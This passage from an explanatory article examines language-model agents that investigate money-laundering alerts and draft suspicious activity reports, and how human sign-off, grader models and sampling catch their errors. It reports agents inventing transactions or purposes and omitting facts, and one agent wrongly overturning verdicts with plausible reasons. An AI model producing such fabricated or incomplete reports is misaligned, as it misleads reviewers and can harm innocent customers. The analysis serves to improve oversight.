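A customer in his position may have a stronger claim from July 2027. If a bank uses an automated process and then moves him to closer checks or ends his account, Article 76 gives him a right to have the decision explained and to challenge it. The Dutch Banking Association cites Article 76 as a limit on transparency towards individuals, but the article also grants this right, and the only limit in its text concerns reports to the financial intelligence unit. The right is to an explanation of the decision, however, so a bank could tell a customer that it was unable to verify his income and still not reveal its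 model's features or threshold.

### The ban on tipping off and the customer's challenge

Banks often give customers much less than that. *Uitspraak 2025 0043* (2025), a decision by the Dutch financial complaints body Kifid, concerns someone who opened an account at bunq in February 2024 and lost it five weeks later. The bank's message referred to "unusual activities and discrepancies" compared with normal day-to-day banking. A customer who reads this cannot tell whether the problem was a cash deposit, a foreign transfer or a mistake in the data, so they do not know which document to send.

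One reason for such vagueness is the ban on tipping off. EU law forbids banks and their staff from telling customers that they have been or will be reported, or that a money-laundering analysis is or may be under way. US law forbids a bank from telling anyone involved in a transaction that it has reported the transaction, or from revealing information that would let them work this out. These bans are meant to stop launderers from moving the money or destroying evidence before the police arrive.

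The ban applies to the report, but in practice it also affects explanations of other decisions. Suppose the bank reports the instructor and closes her account because she cannot explain the €35,000. It may not mention the report, but it can tell her that it could not establish where the cash came from, which she already knows because the senior analyst asked her about it. She can then send a missing bank statement or a letter from her father's notary, and the bank has to reconsider whether to end the relationship.

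But if a bank gives precise reasons to every customer except those it has reported, a customer who gets a vague letter can tell they have been reported. The bank should decide which facts it can safely disclose for each type of case, and use the same wording whether or not it has filed a report. This excludes some useful detail, but it is much better than sending everyone a sentence about unusual activities.

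Someone other than the employee who made the decision should handle the customer's challenge. This reviewer should see the whole file, including the reasons for the model's output and any report, because the customer cannot see these and nobody else in the process can compare them with what she says. The reviewer also needs the power to keep the account open, since otherwise the challenge cannot change the outcome.

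A customer has almost no way to see the report itself. The Dutch Banking Association quotes a recital (an explanatory passage) of the new regulation, according to which access to information about a report would seriously undermine the fight against money laundering. Under the recital, the customer may instead ask the data protection authority to check whether the bank processed her data lawfully, and may go to court. The authority should be able to tell her that it has made the necessary checks and whether the processing was lawful, but she may never learn whether there was a report.

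## Does human sign-off still work when software investigates?

A customer who may never learn of a report about her depends on the bank's staff to get it right. Until recently, the staff who decided a case had also gathered the evidence. In the driving instructor's case, analysts opened the account records, searched the press, asked her about the cash and read the notary's inventory. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can now do much of this work. They search the records, recommend an outcome and draft the report, which a person then reads and signs.

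A triage model produces only a score, so an analyst still has to find out what happened, whereas a language model writes a finished account that the reviewer has to check for errors and omissions.

The language model works as an agent and chooses its own next step. *AMLBench* (2026), a test of such agents on real cases of laundering through cryptocurrencies, writes each step as

$$a_t = \pi(g, D, H_{t-1})$$

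where π is the language model, *g* is the written guidance, *D* is the list of searches it can run and $H_{t-1}$ is the case so far, including earlier search results. The output $a_t$ is either more searches or a final report. The investigation ends when the model requests no more searches and submits a valid report. So the software also determines when to stop looking, which used to be the analyst's job.

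### Co-Investigator AI, step by step

Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, describe a system that drafts suspicious activity reports. They had first given raw case data directly to GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now several generations old. The drafts were acceptable in simple cases. In complicated ones, the models invented conversations and transactions, although their instructions told them not to add anything, and correcting the drafts took as much time as the software had saved. Naik and colleagues therefore split the work into steps:

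1. **Preparation.** Software turns the transactions and customer data behind an alert into structured summaries. A separate model masks names and other sensitive details before any data goes to an outside language model.
2. **Planning.** Machine-learning models rank the likely types of crime, such as elder exploitation or money mules. A planning agent uses this ranking, and any input from the investigator, to choose which specialist agents to run.
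3. **Evidence gathering.** Seven specialist agents look for particular signs, such as sudden bursts of payments, high-risk countries or logins from odd places. Another agent searches the news and sanctions lists.
4. **Drafting.** A writing agent combines the findings into a narrative and sets out its reasoning, with confidence scores.
5. **Grading.** A second model compares the amounts, dates and names in the draft with the prepared data. It also looks for contradictions and omissions by comparing the draft with the specialist agents' findings.
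6. **Human review.** An investigator corrects and completes the draft, and the system uses these edits to improve later drafts.

Splitting an investigation into steps is better than asking one model for a report, because somebody can inspect the output of each step. But the human investigator mostly comes in at the end. If the preparation step drops a payment, the specialist agents cannot find it, the draft does not mention it, and the grading model has no record of it.

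During development, Naik and colleagues used another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to compare the drafts with narratives that investigators had written. They describe the scores as consistently high but do not report them. Six experienced investigators at a global fintech company then rated drafts from 1 to 5. The paper does not state how many drafts they rated or whether the underlying cases were typical. Naik and colleagues thank an investigations team for reviewing parts of the system, so the raters may have been the developers' colleagues.

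On a scale of one to five, the investigators gave the drafts an average of 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for time saved. Naik and colleagues divided these ratings by five and reported that the drafts were "70% complete" and saved around 61% of investigators' time. This is a mistake because a rating doesn't measure time. By the same conversion, a system with the lowest possible rating would save 20%. The paper reports no timings and no comparison with investigators who worked without the system. Its ratings show that six professionals found the drafts moderately useful.

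*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a review that covers Co-Investigator AI, recommends that evaluations of such systems also measure whether drafts are complete, match the evidence and help analysts, and whether analysts trust them too readily. The ratings cover completeness and helpfulness only as opinions.

### A prototype for the whole process

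Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard (2025), in *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance*, went further and tried to automate everything from checking new customers to reporting suspicious ones. They worked for eight weeks with a Danish startup that was applying for a licence to handle crypto-assets. They tested their system on 816,227 public trades in game-related digital collectibles on the OpenSea marketplace, which produced about 3.06 million alerts.

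The working system used fixed rules to score trades, language-model agents to investigate alerts and draft reports, and a log to record every step. Machine-learning detection models and full central coordination of the agents existed only in the design. In one example, the system described a new account that had repeatedly traded with the same seller at $60–65, below the level that triggers identity checks, and produced a report "ready for submission" to the financial intelligence unit.

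Compliance staff assessed the system's reports in structured walkthroughs, partly against the Danish financial intelligence unit's template for a good report. They found them meaningful, but no regulator had accepted the system and nobody had used it at scale. The test did not measure how many laundering cases the system caught.

Axelsen and colleagues estimate that the system could cut the work per report by more than 98%, because it drafts a report in under a minute and an analyst needs about two hours. That would leave less than 2.4 minutes per report, which is almost no time for a person to check the draft. If a reviewer spent 30 minutes on each draft, the saving would still be about 74%.

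The small games company in their example would have the same problem. It would have 450,000 alerts a year and six to eight compliance staff, who would have one and a half to two minutes for each case if they read every one.

Axelsen and colleagues do not think software can fully replace human oversight yet, partly because errors accumulate over many steps. If each of six steps were right 97% of the time and their errors were unrelated, all six would be right in about 83% of cases.

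### Deployments and tests in 2026

The Paypers' *Genpact launches banking analyst suite for AML reviews* reports that AMP, a financial services company in Australia and New Zealand, is among the first users of Genpact software that carries out the whole first-level investigation of an alert and recommends the next step. An analyst must approve any regulated action. Genpact projects that the software will cut handling time by up to 80%.

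The best-known figures come from McKinsey, a consultancy that helps banks introduce such systems. McKinsey thinks agents could reduce the human work in these investigations by 30–50%, and says it has seen banks cut human processing time by more than 40%, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*, a news-agency summary of an October 2026 report. McKinsey's earlier article, *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime*, put the gain from AI tools that only assist investigators at 15–20%.

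A 40% saving is plausible because collecting documents takes a lot of an analyst's time. CafeF's *McKinsey*, a Vietnamese news report on another McKinsey paper from the same month, notes that the results come mainly from the firm's own projects at European banks in 2025 and 2026. Neither news report gives the number of banks or cases, or shows whether analysts missed fewer launderers.

CafeF also reports that agents did worse on tasks that need judgement, such as deciding whether a customer's behaviour makes sense or whether a negative news story is about the right person. This matters for tools that search the web for bad news about customers. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) presents one such tool and tests it on politicians, sanctioned people and others on watchlists, and on clean names from academic sources.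 The tool could tell high-risk from low-risk people, but a harder test would be an innocent customer who shares a name with a convicted fraudster.

OCBC, the Singapore bank that tested the money-mule system described earlier, has a language model write a short explanation of each alert. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* reports that analysts confirmed 89% of the system's alerts, compared with 61% under the old rules. This is a good result for the detection model, but we can learn little from it about the written explanations.

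OCBC gives the language model the ten inputs, out of 280, that most affected the score and instructs it to mention nothing else. This should make the model less likely to invent details, but the text cannot include an innocent explanation that lies outside those ten inputs.

In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) tested whether an agent's investigation improves on an ordinary model's score. The test used 60 simulated mobile payments, half of them fraudulent, selected because the model was unsure about them. The agent could look up the payment, the model's score and the main reasons for it, the accounts involved and similar past cases. The model alone was right in 43 cases and the agent in 39. The agent changed eight of the model's verdicts, six of them wrongly, and gave a coherent reason for each wrong change.

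Six out of eight could be chance, and the cases were simulated fraud, not laundering. The coherent reasons are a bigger concern for human sign-off, because a reviewer could not have told good verdicts from bad ones by the quality of the writing. A bank could have a person review every case on which the agent and the model disagree. In this test, that would have caught the six new mistakes, but the agent and the model were also both wrong in 15 of the 52 cases on which they agreed.

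### A draft with two errors

Suppose a self-employed carpenter pays a Polish dealer €30,000 for a saw on 3 March. The dealer cannot deliver and returns the money on 20 April. The next day the carpenter pays €28,500 to a man who is selling a used saw. Money that arrives and leaves within a day is typical of a mule account, so the bank's system raises an alert. An agent searches the previous 30 days and drafts this report:

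> On 20 April the customer received €30,000 from a Polish company for consulting services. On 21 April he sent €28,500 to a private individual. The customer has no known consulting business. The speed of the transfers suggests he is moving money for others.

The business purpose in the draft is invented, since the records don't mention consulting. The draft also omits the 3 March payment, which shows that the €30,000 was a refund.

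A careful reader can suspect from the draft alone that the transfer's stated purpose was invented, because it is odd for a carpenter to sell consulting services and the draft does not explain how the bank knows about them. The reader can confirm this just by opening the transfer record, which gives no purpose. But few readers would have questioned the draft if it had said "for kitchen cabinets". An invention like that could also lead a reviewer to close an alert on someone who is laundering money.

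The draft contains no sign of the missing payment. Every date and amount in it is correct, and a reviewer who checked them all would still report an innocent man. The reviewer can find the payment only by opening the account and looking further back than the software did, or by asking the carpenter.

A checklist might even reward the invented purpose. According to The Tribune, McKinsey claims that agents' reports were more complete than analysts' reports when measured against predefined checklists. If a checklist requires the payment's purpose, this draft would pass, but a draft that left the purpose blank instead of inventing one would fail.

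### When one model grades another

Banks can have a second model check drafts before a person sees them, as in Co-Investigator AI. This works best for catching errors in what the draft states. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a checker that extracts each input and value from a written explanation and compares them with the source table. If the explanation has €13,000 where the table has €30,000, the checker reports an error.

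But if the text omits a value, the checker has nothing to extract or compare. When it finds no errors, it labels the text "100% faithful", which a busy reviewer could easily take to mean that the text is complete.

A common measure of reliability has the same limitation. *DeepFaith* (2026), on reports about cyberattacks, uses

$$F = \frac{\text{claims supported by the evidence}}{\text{all claims in the report}}$$

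Tying the text to structured evidence and checking it afterwards raised *F* from 0.68, the score for a language model alone, to 0.92. At 0.92, a report with 25 claims still contains two unsupported ones. Leaving out the carpenter's first payment does not lower *F*, because the formula counts only claims the report makes.

To measure omissions, a bank would need someone to go through the original records and list the facts that a good report should contain.

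Some newer designs have a model look for missing evidence. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), also from cybersecurity, one model proposes an explanation of an alert, and a second model, which doesn't share the first's working context, challenges it. The challenger can flag missing evidence, and a third model, acting as judge, can order another round of searches. In the carpenter's case, the challenger might raise the question of whether he had ever paid the Polish company. The approach is promising, but if both models have only the last 30 days of data, the challenger has to generate that question without any hint from the data.

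*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* proposes that every recommendation cite its evidence and list contradictory or missing evidence separately. It also proposes counterfactual checks, in which testers change a fact slightly and see whether the recommendation and its reasons change sensibly. A bank could run the carpenter's case twice, dating the first payment 3 March in one run and 3 April in the other. If the agent recommends a report in the first run and closes the alert in the second, the testers have found the 30-day limit.

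### Comparing the safeguards

The second model can filter out many errors, but the bank still needs to know whether its staff catch the rest. The table shows how four safeguards apply to the carpenter's draft.

| Safeguard | Invented purpose | Omitted payment | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Links from each claim to its source | Easy to catch, if someone opens the link | Not caught | Reviewers may stop opening links |
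| Independent investigation of a sample | Caught | Usually caught | Covers only a few cases |
| Planted errors | Shows how often reviewers catch inventions | Shows how often they catch omissions | Finds no errors in real drafts |
| Limits on closing and filing | A person must approve it first | A person must approve it first | The person may approve it anyway |

Source links require the least effort of these measures. They let a reviewer check a claim by opening one record instead of searching the account, and a bank can automatically block any draft with an unlinked claim. The draft should also state which accounts and dates the software searched, such as "22 March to 21 April", so that the reviewer at least knows what the search left out.

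In an independent investigation, a second analyst works the case from the original records before reading the draft. Suppose 5% of drafts omit a fact that would change the outcome. If analysts reinvestigate 60 random cases, they have about a 95% chance of coming across at least one such draft. At 45 minutes per case, this takes 45 hours. If only 2% of drafts omit such a fact, the chance falls to about 70%.

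A bank can test its reviewers by taking 40 finished drafts, inserting an invented purpose in 20 and deleting an important payment from the other 20. If reviewers catch 16 of the inventions but only three of the omissions, their sign-off is a reasonable check on what a draft states but a poor way to catch what it leaves out. The bank would then have a good reason to spend more on independent investigations and less on a second reading of every draft.

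Limits on the software matter most when the other safeguards fail. A bank could bar the software from filing any report, and from closing an alert when a search has failed, a claim has no source or repeated runs disagree. Commerzbank seems to go further. According to The Tribune's summary, its former compliance chief, Hans-Georg Beyer, says "all judgments remain with our team". This protects customers only if the team has enough time to make those judgments.

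The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*, which covers the second McKinsey paper, puts human oversight at 70–75% of the running cost when an agent performs a customer service task in a bank, and running the model at 20–25%. A manager who wants to save more money will therefore look at the reviewers first. McKinsey mentions checking samples instead of every output as one way to cut costs, but warns that in regulated work this is a decision about risk as well as efficiency.

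If a bank can adopt only one of the four safeguards, it should probably choose the independent sample, because it is the only one that finds omissions in real cases. It also shows how often the drafts are wrong, which the bank needs to know before deciding how much else to check.

### Are the drafts more consistent?

Supporters argue that software treats similar cases alike. Naik and colleagues point out that the quality of human narratives varies with the investigator's experience and workload. McKinsey adds that agents can use the same period of transactions and the same structure in every report, which makes reports easier to compare and audit.

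Software can reach different conclusions about the same case even when it presents them in the same format. The second McKinsey paper cites published evaluations in which repeated runs on the same input agreed between 72% and 100% of the time. One bank accepted 70% as its minimum for checking new customers. That is too low for a decision to report someone, because whether the bank reports the carpenter could depend on which run the reviewer saw.

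Software can also make the same mistake every time. Some analysts would have looked back 90 days and found the carpenter's first payment, while software with a 30-day limit would miss every refund older than that. But a uniform mistake is easier to fix. Developers can change the limit to 90 days and rerun the old cases, which is much quicker than retraining 50 analysts.

### Will staff forget how to investigate?

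Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that success in this work increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust machine output. Analysts have mostly learned to do this by putting cases together themselves. Someone who has traced a few refunds will ask about the carpenter's earlier payments, but a new analyst who has only read finished drafts may not think to. Junior staff also usually start on the easy alerts, which banks give to software first.

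No one seems to have published a measurement of this effect among anti-money laundering analysts. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop.

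Experts did no better than novices in the test by Ogbeide and colleagues, so banks may also have less skill to lose than they think. But the test did not cover deciding what to look up and whom to ask, which analysts would stop practising.

A bank can limit the loss by having every analyst investigate one case in ten without the software. If the software cuts the time per case from 45 minutes to 22.5, this raises the average to about 25 minutes, so the bank saves 45% of investigation time instead of 50%. If the bank picks these cases at random and runs the software on them separately, they also serve as the independent sample.
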